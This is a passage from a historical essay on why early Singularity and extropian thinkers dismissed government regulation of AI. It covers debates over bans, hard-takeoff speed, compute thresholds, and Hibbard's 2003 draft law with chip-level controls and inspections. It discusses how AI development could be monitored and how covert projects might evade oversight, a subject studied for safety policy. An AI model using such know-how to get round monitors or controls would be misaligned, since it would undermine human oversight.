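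The essay became a slogan, and many people on the later forum LessWrong took it as a reason to keep politics out of discussion. It may have discouraged some of them from learning how governments work or from proposing laws. But it is weak evidence about why the early discussion left out government action. Yudkowsky was giving advice about partisan examples, and he wrote in the same essay that politics is an important subject to which people should apply their reason. He did not argue against proposing treaties or safety inspections. The essay was also published in 2007, too late to influence what Vinge wrote in 1993 or what More wrote in 2000.

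If a taboo existed before 2007, the extropians did not observe it. In 1997 More was advertising magazine articles on how to abolish income tax and how free markets could take over the useful functions of government, and in 2002 members of the list argued openly about Hughes's essay.

### What lack of means leaves unexplained

Poverty and obscurity are enough to explain why nobody ran a campaign, but they do not explain what people wrote. Vinge could easily have added a paragraph in favour of a treaty, but he used the space to dismiss a ban, and More could have ended his reply to Joy by recommending inspections. People who favour a law but cannot get it passed will normally still say it would be a good idea, as Hughes and Hibbard did on the same mailing lists and with no more money.

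The community also did some political organising, but to prevent restrictions on AI. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, which Hughes describes as an extropian political action committee that would unite groups in defence of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Its intended opponents ranged from Bill Joy to Greenpeace. Hughes wrote in 2002 that the group was still being set up, so a shortage of means evidently slowed this project too. Even so, the extropians were prepared to enter politics when they believed it threatened something they cared about.

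The Singularity Institute also had a little capacity for publicity. When it gained charitable status, it announced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. It was trying to persuade the people who might build a superintelligence, not anyone who might supervise them. In April 2004 it appointed Michael Anissimov as advocacy director. According to Emerson, his duties were to speak at conferences, reach out to communities and write for a wider audience.

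That summer the institute ran a public campaign, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The film took its name from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which three built-in laws are supposed to stop robots from harming people. Emerson wanted volunteers to build a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", that would encourage "critical, technical thinking" about whether such rules could make an AI moral. The institute chose to present a design problem to filmgoers who were already thinking about dangerous robots. It could as easily have included a page about who should check an AI before its makers switched it on.

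A defender of the explanation could reply that a tiny group has to concentrate on what it does best. The institute made this argument about technology. It had chosen AI over direct brain-computer links because a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI, and it said it would branch out if it had the resources. The same reasoning could justify leaving government to others. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that work on government would achieve less than work on design, and a small budget does not show that. The institute also did not usually let its size limit its plans. In May 2004, when its development team had two confirmed members, it was preparing to build the world's first artificial general intelligence.

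It is also unclear how far anyone tested the state's lack of interest. When Yudkowsky appealed for funds in 2002, he discussed large foundations, small foundations and wealthy individuals, but no public research agency, although DARPA had provided most of the money for American AI research since the 1960s. DARPA would very probably have turned him down, since he had no doctorate and no military application. But if the circle assumed it would be refused without asking, that assumption could have come as easily from its opinion of governments as from any experience of them.

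The two kinds of explanation may have reinforced each other. People without access to government get little practice thinking about what it could do, and they may find it comforting to believe that it could do nothing useful. The community's small size would then have directly caused its inaction and indirectly caused its arguments. But Hughes and Hibbard were just as remote from power and came to the opposite conclusion.

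### Growth as a test

If lack of means was the main obstacle, interest in government action should have risen as the community gained money and members and as AI became visibly more capable. One early advance in AI had no such effect. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The National Research Council noted that almost every major American newspaper covered the match. A year later, none of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's ideas proposed any government action. This is a weak test, because Deep Blue could only play chess and didn't give regulators anything new to regulate.

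The institute's income provides a better one. According to *SIAI*, donations increased markedly from 2006, and in 2007 three people, including Peter Thiel, gave $323,000 between them. The institute reported spending $101,577 on that year's Singularity Summit, enough to pay at least one person to work on policy. Its notes of a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) show four full-time employees and expenses of around $500,000 a year. Much larger philanthropic grants came later, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts the institute's 2024 expenses at $6.51 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 donors since 2000.

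This growth makes it possible to separate two causes, because the money began to arrive several years before AI systems that the general public would notice. If the community had only been too poor to approach governments, it should have started approaching them soon after 2007. If the obstacle was that officials had no product or industry to look at, little should have changed until AI companies became large and their systems impressive, and then officials should have become interested whether or not anyone lobbied them.

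The explanation also implies that people who kept quiet because they lacked the means to seek a law would have asked for one once they had the opportunity. That cannot be true of Vinge, More and Yudkowsky, who had already argued that government action would fail.

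## Explanation: the belief that no law could work

The reason participants gave most often for leaving governments out was that no law could do any good. Some thought a ban would fail to stop the technology, and others thought legislators who tried to make AI safe would make it more dangerous. These two beliefs need different evidence, because an official can enforce a ban without being able to recognise a safe machine.

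### Vinge on frightened governments

In his 1993 talk, Vinge wrote that progress towards superintelligence would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In *Technological Singularity*, a revised text of the talk, Vinge (1993) also applied this reasoning to rules inside the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

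The conclusion about governments does not quite follow. A state wants a military advantage because it expects to survive and use it. A government that truly feared extinction would gain nothing by building the machine first, and if all governments felt that way, the "someone else" would have to be a private group that could build it in spite of them. Vinge asserted at the start of the passage that if the Singularity can happen, it will, but he did not argue that such a group could exist.

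Vinge's reasoning is stronger for the steps leading to superintelligence. Each improvement in automation is useful in itself, and nobody knows which will be the last safe one, so governments that want all the earlier improvements may stop too late. Vinge still thought people could influence how the Singularity began, and he recommended research on closer cooperation between people and computers.

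### Whose hands

Late in 1998 Yudkowsky made a more specific version of the argument on the extropians' list. He feared "grey goo", molecular machines that copy themselves until they consume the living world, and he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive before anyone could build them. But he wrote that he could not even try to slow nanotechnology, because that would put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. Billy Brown, another member, quoted the remark and disputed the fear behind it. Brown thought even simple devices would be so hard to design that progress would come in small steps, and that no group would ever get far ahead. If so, a country that paused could watch its rivals and resume before they had won.

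The subject came up again in September 1999, when a member called Edwin Evans thought that a ban on nanotechnology might work, since developing it took a lot of money and organisation. He also thought that regulation would become harder and more dangerous the longer governments waited. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that under a ban, Iraq rather than the United States would get nanotechnology. He added that if anyone restricted AI, the project would have to go ahead in secret, without public supervision or correction of its errors. He evidently thought that outside scrutiny made AI safer, but he saw the law as a threat to scrutiny rather than a way to provide it.

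A member writing as den Otter, who wanted someone to monitor AI research and curb it if necessary, objected that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea. Yudkowsky accepted the example and narrowed his claim. He now wrote that trying to stop a technology's creation did only harm, but that he fully favoured stopping its proliferation. If Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would want the company to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get it.

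This distinction is less firm than it looks, because every country after the first that develops the bomb is also creating it. Stopping a second country means stopping its research, with inspections and controls on materials, and if those methods can work against the second developer, they might also work against the first. Den Otter made part of this point when he replied that the best way to prevent the spread of a technology was to hold it back for as long as possible. The two men disagreed about whether anyone should restrain AI, but both doubted that governments and their laws could stop dangerous research. Den Otter preferred to dissuade individual scientists from doing it.

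Robert Bradbury gave a physical reason for such doubts. Mining uranium, separating radioactive material and launching rockets are large, expensive operations that are fairly easy to observe. Biotechnology and nanotechnology need little material or space, and their costs were falling, so he thought basement operations were highly probable. He had heard that a couple of scientists in Moscow had assembled an atomic force microscope, an instrument for examining surfaces at the atomic scale, during the worst of Russia's financial crisis. Bradbury did not mention AI, but anyone who thought an AI project was equally easy to hide could use the same argument.

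Yudkowsky soon made opposition to bans one of his movement's principles. He admitted in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that his circle had inherited its dislike of suppression from anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction, but added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave other reasons. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that transhumanists who feared different technologies would waste their effort sabotaging one another. A politician persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well. Nor could anyone know for sure that a technology was safe to suppress, since nanotechnology research might turn out to be necessary for AI.

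Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a very short world war, and wanted AI to arrive first. A law that delayed nanotechnology would have served his purpose, but he opposed it anyway. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not conclusive, because he also feared that the law would end up covering AI.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started from similar premises and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. He had always considered intelligent robots science fiction. By 2000, he expected the computers of about 2030 to be a million times as powerful as current personal computers, which he thought would be enough to build such robots.

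Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause accidents or abuses on a vast scale. Companies were developing them for profit, which made them harder to contain than weapons developed in government laboratories.

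Joy considered other defences before he recommended relinquishment. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of defensive molecular machines, but Joy thought it could itself attack the biosphere. He believed that shields against robots and engineered organisms would have similar problems. He thought the only realistic alternative was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

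Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, unilaterally and without conditions. By Joy's account, the Americans realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy, so the country was safer not developing them. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy wanted a similar system of verification on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". Companies would need new protection for their intellectual property in return for letting inspectors in. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

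That was the weakest part of his case. Small projects that need no special materials are the hardest for inspectors to catch, and he had just argued that the new technologies would make such projects possible. He also admitted that commercial and military uses would be hard to separate. He did not say which AI research people should give up, so nobody could test whether an inspector would recognise it.

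Joy and his critics agreed that a small group might one day build something catastrophic. Joy concluded that everyone had to hold back, but his critics, including Max More in his reply for the Extropy Institute, thought nobody could enforce that. *Suppressing technologies can kill people*, a June 2001 message to the extropians' list, recommended the blunter answer that suppression is as deadly as a loaded gun because it could delay a cure for cancer. That answer does not fit well with the claim that bans are futile, since a ban can kill patients only if it succeeds in delaying the cure.

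### Why regulation would choose the wrong rules

In June 2001, Yudkowsky published his fullest argument against government action in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He compared three policies, giving regulation and relinquishment a minus each and "selective support", which he recommended, a plus.

He believed that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that this already favoured safety because those researchers were also the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. He thought regulation would replace their judgement with that of Congress or a committee, which would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible.

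Yudkowsky expected the committee to find the wrong guidelines plausible, because people imagine an AI as a hostile person they must restrain. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the style of Asimov's laws. He argued that an AI has no natural desire for dominance, and that if an AI no longer wants to be Friendly, its designers have already lost. His own design would let an AI modify itself and treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence it could weigh and correct. He thought a legislator who saw AI as an enemy to be confined would regard these features as loopholes and forbid them.

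This is still a good objection to laws that prescribe how to design a mind. It is much weaker against laws that limit the size of projects or require developers to report accidents, since legislators can write those without any theory of how an AI thinks.

Yudkowsky then wrote that a review board of eminent scientists could do some good if there were enough leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. The board could improve that project without understanding Friendly AI better than the best researchers, or even the average ones. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust the process that put the smartest researchers in the lead.

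His condition is fairly easy to meet. Suppose that each leading project independently has a one in ten chance of being less competent than the board. With three projects, the chance that at least one is less competent is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One flawed superintelligence could be enough to kill everyone, so the worst project matters more than the average one. Yudkowsky recognised this danger elsewhere in the chapter, writing that if computing power became so abundant that careless projects had the advantage, humanity might survive ten first-rank competitors but not a hundred. His objection to the board's interference still stands, but its strength depends on the board's powers. A board that could only halt projects could not force a bad theory on a good team, but it could delay that team while a worse one caught up.

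He also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. An inspector could check fairly easily whether a molecular machine encrypted its own blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines recommended, but would find it much harder to check whether an AI's programmers had rationalised when they explained its goals to it. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which divides a program into clean, separate parts. People who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law with requirements that a court could verify objectively and that would guarantee a Friendly AI if met.

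The word "guarantee" makes this standard almost impossible to meet. Building codes do not prevent every collapse, but legislators pass them because they make collapses rarer. Yudkowsky did not consider whether a law might cut the risk by half. Such a law would be worth having even though, as a defender of his could answer, humanity cannot learn from a disaster that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky also argued that if the state adopted one theory of Friendly AI, including his own, political influence would replace open debate and researchers would improve the theory more slowly. The concern was reasonable, since he expected to improve his own theory with time. He also distrusted anyone who argued that a bright idea entitled them to power over others. He wanted people who could judge a project freely to put informal pressure on it, perhaps with the help of design checklists, test problems and performance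 measures. Regulators could use the same tools, but he did not think they would use them well.

### The best researchers as the safest

Much of this case depended on the belief that the researchers best at building AI would also be the safest. Without that belief, the smartest team's lead is not reassuring, and a mediocre review board that insists on caution may be better than a brilliant project that does not. Yudkowsky gave little evidence for the belief. He wrote that anyone able to build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary processor of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and "hopefully knows far more than I do about Friendly AI". He did list the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary as a separate factor, but he gave little weight to the possibility that a very intelligent person could also have money or fame at stake.

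The belief may have come from a broader view that intelligence and goodness go together. In December 2004 Yudkowsky told SL4 that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed relatives and others who had told him in his youth that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but said that arguing against them had set him up for his later mistake about AI. By 2001 he had stopped assuming that a superintelligent machine would be good, but he still counted on the smartest researchers to be the safest.

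He later stopped relying on the best researchers. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he told a newspaper that some employees of the AI company Anthropic were noticeably better than the rest of the field and that the management of its rival OpenAI was noticeably worse. He added that these differences did not matter and that the law should treat them all the same.

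### Relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky's arguments against relinquishment were more about whether anyone had the power to carry it out than about how a ban would be designed. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to act as a "we". If it were, it could end world hunger more easily than it could stop AI. Even if the United States and most other countries adopted a ban, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement".

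He accepted that relinquishment could make sense for a technology like cloning, where opponents may be satisfied if it stays rare and expensive. He thought AI was different because a single success anywhere would change everything. He wanted to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could turn it away from computing. This test is unfair because it requires complete success, and a delay in building superintelligence could be valuable even if it did not last forever.

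He thought a failed campaign for relinquishment would also do harm. Frightened people want to do something, even the wrong thing, so its supporters would not plan for somebody building AI anyway. If they gained enough power to start banning it, they would drive projects into secrecy, prevent academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI and give the lead to groups that cared less about safety.

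He used numbers to illustrate how fear distorts such choices. Rather than accept a 20% risk of extinction, a frightened person may choose a gamble with a supposed 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The gamble carries a 0.95 × 0.9, or roughly 86%, chance of extinction, which is much worse than 20%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 20%. If *r* is the risk of extinction when careful people build AI without a ban, and the risk if a ban fails is still 90%, then a ban that works with probability *p* is the better choice whenever (1 − *p*) × 0.9 is less than *r*. If *r* is 20%, the ban needs a better than 78% chance of working. If *r* is 80%, a 12% chance is enough. A person who lost confidence in the careful builders could therefore go from opposing a ban to demanding one without becoming more optimistic about enforcement.

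Yudkowsky's alternative was selective support, which meant choosing the technology one wanted to come first and speeding it up. Its great advantage was that it did not require a minimum amount of political power. A campaign for a law achieves little until the law passes, but each extra donor or programmer could help a Friendly AI project immediately. This was the reasoning behind the Singularity Institute's own project and its appeals to other developers.

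The weakness of the strategy is that its supporters cannot easily help only the careful part of a field. *Book Review*, a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote the book, as saying that they now regard some effects of the institute's work "with ambivalence or regret". The institute introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, to their first major funder at a conference it organised. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. These companies might well have appeared anyway. But people could accept the institute's message that superintelligence was possible and important without accepting its views on how to build it safely.

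### The falling line

The picture of the lone hacker rested on Yudkowsky's argument that a researcher with more computing power needed less insight to create an AI. He imagined a line for the intelligence required, which in 2001 lay far above the human level but was slowly falling. Each of the best current projects was a peak below the line. Somebody would create AI when the line fell far enough to touch the highest peak.

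The intelligence needed to make an AI Friendly would not fall in the same way as the intelligence needed to build one, because Friendliness was a problem of understanding and design. At first, building an AI would take more intelligence than making it Friendly, so anyone who could build one should also be able to make it Friendly. Later, building one would become the easier task, and people could do it without being able to make the AI safe. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build one. With a single computer a thousand times more powerful than a human brain, or a global network a million times more powerful, somebody might even create one by accident.

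Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create a Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough. On this view, a law that slowed AI research but not computer hardware would be worse than useless, because by the time researchers built AI, less capable people could build it too.

### A five-year example

Engineers can now measure something close to the falling line, namely how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability declines. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computation used to train it, *k* is the benefit from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families gave them an average *k* of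 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The estimate is very uncertain, since the three families' results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold, and adds that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times each year. The table applies these rates for five years to a training run that costs $100 million today.

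| Yearly gain from better methods | Fall in computation needed after five years | Cost of the same result, with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $27 million |
| 3 times | 243 times | $111,000 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | $3,500 |
| 50 times | 312.5 million times | 9 cents |

At the central rate, a hobbyist could afford in 2031 what only a large company can afford in 2026, which is very close to Yudkowsky's picture. The result in the last row is absurd, which shows that projecting the highest estimates forward is unwise.

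The cost of training one small model suggests that the table's central rate overstates how quickly training gets cheaper for a hobbyist. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the cost of training the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 at $43,000 to $50,000. In January 2026, one programmer could beat that model's score on a standard set of tests for about $73, in about three hours on a single machine with eight chips. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. The central rate, which includes cheaper hardware, is a factor of 7.8 a year and would have cut the cost by a factor of more than a million in that time. At GPT-2's rate, the $100 million run would still cost about $1 million after five years.

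Scale may explain much of the gap. Ho and colleagues warn that the speed of improvement may depend on how much computation a project uses, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that it does. Better methods made developers who kept increasing their computation tens of thousands of times more efficient, while the gains for smaller developers were much closer to those from hardware alone. Some innovations also look modest at small scale, so researchers may not recognise their value until they have spent heavily on computing. In that case, a limit on very large projects would also slow the discovery of the methods that a lone hacker would later use. Yudkowsky did not allow for this, since he assumed that the requirements for building superintelligence would keep falling just as fast under a ban.

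The falling line also describes how cheaply someone can repeat a result, but for superintelligence the first success matters most. So far, developers have trained the most capable models in large data centres, with many specialised chips and enough electricity to be noticed. In Bradbury's terms, these projects are closer to uranium separation than to a basement laboratory. An inspector can find them, and a government can control chip sales. Joy and Yudkowsky both expected that AI would eventually need no such facilities, and they may yet be right, but the first dangerous systems could come from a project that a government can see.

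A law aimed at large projects would still become less effective over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors who want to catch training to a given capability must monitor more and more computing hardware, or monitor a great deal of it from the start. For the same reason, regulators would have to lower any compute threshold, which is the amount of computation above which a rule applies to a computer or training run. At the table's central rate, the cost of a $100 million run would fall to $10,000 in about four and a half years, or in about ten years at GPT-2's slower rate.

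The value of those years would depend on how researchers used them. Yudkowsky thought delay would not make Friendly AI any easier, because faster computers do not help people understand it. But by his own account the problem needed thought more than computing power, and a law restricting only the largest computers would have left people free to work on it.

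## Explanation: a takeoff too fast for politics

People who expected a hard takeoff could doubt that lawmakers would have time to pass anything, which even the arguments against bans and regulation had assumed. In such a takeoff, a seed AI in an obscure laboratory might learn to improve its own design and go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks. No legislature could hold a hearing that quickly, let alone pass a law and hire inspectors, and government policy hardly matters if it is bound to come too late.

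LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a takeoff could be that fast. Small genetic differences between chimpanzees and humans produced an enormous difference in ability, so a small improvement to an AI might also make it far more capable. There might also be an "overhang" of resources. If programmers find the right method late, for example, the world will already have plenty of computers to run the AI.

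The inference depends on secrecy as well as speed. If an AI takes a year to double its ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series finishes within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). A government that notices at the end of the first doubling has a year left to act, but one that notices only after the seventh has less than six days. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last because the problems get harder, as Hanson argued in 1998, there is no runaway growth.

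In October 2000, members of the extropians' list argued about the speed and secrecy of AI development. The programmer Hal Finney expected AI to improve slowly. He reasoned that people of average intelligence had never worked out how to build an AI, so an AI of average intelligence could not improve itself much either. He expected companies to use each advance and the public to argue about intelligent machines long before any superhuman one appeared. A worried society, he thought, might appoint "Turing Police" to restrict research. This was a forecast, and Finney did not say that he wanted such a force.

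Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, agreed that progress would be gradual only "up to a point" and laughed at the idea of a well-informed public. But he argued too that no government would outlaw a huge software market, and that none could watch every line of code every hacker typed. Both objections would apply equally to a slow takeoff.

### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's reply

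The fullest test of the inference came in May 2003, when Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about regulation on SL4 and a mailing list for AI researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's reliance on the good intentions of bright researchers, which Yudkowsky had defended in *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard thought researchers would make the breakthroughs but not decide how to use them. Wealthy organisations would read the research, buy it or hire the people who did it. A government might seize it, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

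The most powerful AIs would therefore run on $5 billion computers owned by such organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 desktop machines. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force both to protect everyone's interests, and an agency to monitor AI development. He compared his proposed rules to those on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He had already seen SL4 members resist regulation as interference with their research when they discussed testimony to a House committee.

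Yudkowsky replied within hours that there was "nothing to fight over". He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, and would have no reason to do anything so "small and mean" as make it serve a company. He thought anyone without that knowledge would fail to get an obedient AI and would probably destroy the world by accident. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason, which he had also given in 2001, was that enough computing power might let people create an AI without understanding it.

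He then listed six assumptions about AI that he believed Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard responded to each one on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", since intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will always obtain the important ones |
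| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone's AI improves gradually at about the same rate | He asked where this came from, and pointed to what his book said about training young AIs |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He had never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They already regulate the design of nuclear plants, though he did not expect AI to be simple |
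| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the public's conflict of interest with developers outweighs the developers' greater competence | AIs built for profit may enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for victory may kill many people |

The assumption about takeoff mattered most to Yudkowsky, and it determined whether he regarded an AI as a subject for government at all. He wrote that his concern was with AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff, and referred Hibbard to Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He was not worried about programs that belonged to powerful organisations and had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If officials could understand the choices involved and the public disagreed about them, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics".

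He also had an objection that did not depend on speed. He could imagine rules simple enough to keep people safe even if they did not really understand intelligence, but he could not write them. The guidelines he could write in 2003 would make a project safe only if its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves. If he was right, even a legislature with fifty years to act would have had nothing useful to enact about how to design an AI.

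### Goertzel's diagnosis

The argument then spread into several threads, some unrelated to takeoff. On 21 May Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She thought Hibbard's faith in them was touching but undeserved. Someone with that opinion of voters would distrust regulation even if takeoff were slow.

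On 23 May, Ben Goertzel tried to identify the main disagreement. He wrote that some people thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, following a radical insight in AI design and a lucky course of self-improvement. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which regulation and careful peer review might be relevant. He thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while the institute was mostly discussing a hard one. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Years later, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he complained that he had never seen the institute set out a clear logical argument for its fears, and that anyone who wanted one had to construct it themselves.

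On 26 May, Hibbard agreed that if the Singularity happened too quickly for the public and the government to act once they realised machines were becoming intelligent, nobody needed to worry about regulation "because it will be too late". But he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, and thought the first such machines might themselves be decades away. He said no current research was making progress on what he called the grounding problem, how to connect a word like "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. Even with that problem solved, he thought a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement, as people do.

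Hibbard's confidence in government depended on this timetable. He thought films and novels had prepared people to fear AI, so when machines began to surprise them, frightened voters would soon make politicians act. The government could then pay for a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Illegal projects would have far less money, and having to hide their computers and staff would slow them down. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and hoped that the world would be more democratic and cooperative by then.

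He also conceded that regulation "would be counter-productive" at that stage, when many experiments were under way but nothing was close to real intelligence. So the most persistent advocate of regulating AI was not asking any government to start. His plan depended on a soft takeoff as much as Yudkowsky's dismissal depended on a hard one. It relied on machines frightening the public while there was still time to pass a law, so waiting for that fright would be fatal in a hard takeoff.

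On the same day Yudkowsky issued his challenge to name one enforceable regulation. Hibbard took three days to answer it.

### Hibbard's draft law

Hibbard began his answer of 29 May by admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. His rule covered any artefact that could learn and perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value, the quantity it learned to increase, had to be "human happiness". Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would measure it.

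Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵. He wanted a number high enough not to restrict ordinary computing and low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than people. Estimates of the human mind's computing power varied widely. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) gives Ray Kurzweil's estimate as 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) operations per second and says that others, such as Hans Moravec's, were a hundred to a thousand times lower. A machine just below Hibbard's limit would have a tenth of the power of a human mind if Kurzweil was right, but 10 to 100 times as much on the lower estimates.

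The rule would not have applied to most weather models, because they did not learn. Learning programs that needed more computing power but could never become intelligent could have received exemptions, and inspectors would have checked how owners used these programs.

He proposed two ways to enforce the rule. The strict version allowed only a government project to build learning machines above the limit, perhaps with several competing designs. The looser version also allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. Designers would have to convince the inspectors that a machine complied, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews.

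Hibbard would have started with chips to find illegal projects. Chips were everywhere, but few factories made them, so the government could require those factories to build controls into the hardware. A powerful chip would detect that it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Hibbard borrowed this idea from an industry plan he opposed, which would have put copyright protection in every chip. A government could also forbid open sales of any chip with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit, and supply such chips only to inspected computing centres. If the cutoff were a thousandth, the public could still buy chips that performed 10¹² operations per second, which he thought plenty for pictures and sound at home.

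An ambitious AI project needs many experts, and Hibbard expected some of them to take bribes or quarrel and inform on one another, which would also make the project hard to keep secret. Abroad, treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would coordinate inspections.

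Hibbard listed ways in which all this could fail. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that performs 10³⁰ operations per second. Novamente, Goertzel's own AI project, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire geniuses.

The draft met most of Yudkowsky's demand. It was specific, and an inspector could enforce much of it by counting chips, without a theory of how minds work. It also described the kind of project that the largest AI companies later built. Hibbard thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a huge, conspicuous facility, and gave the example of one performing 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. Whether his rule would have made a safe outcome more likely depended mainly on the value it imposed.

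### Operations per second and total operations

Hibbard proposed a compute threshold that limited a rate, the number of operations a machine can perform each second, whereas recent laws usually limit a total, the number of operations used to train one model. The two are related like speed and distance, so a slow machine can reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

A machine running continuously at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above the same total. A machine at Hibbard's limit would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. Reaching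 it in 100 days would require about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, nearly 12,000 times his limit.

Biden's order also contained a rate. It required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's figure.

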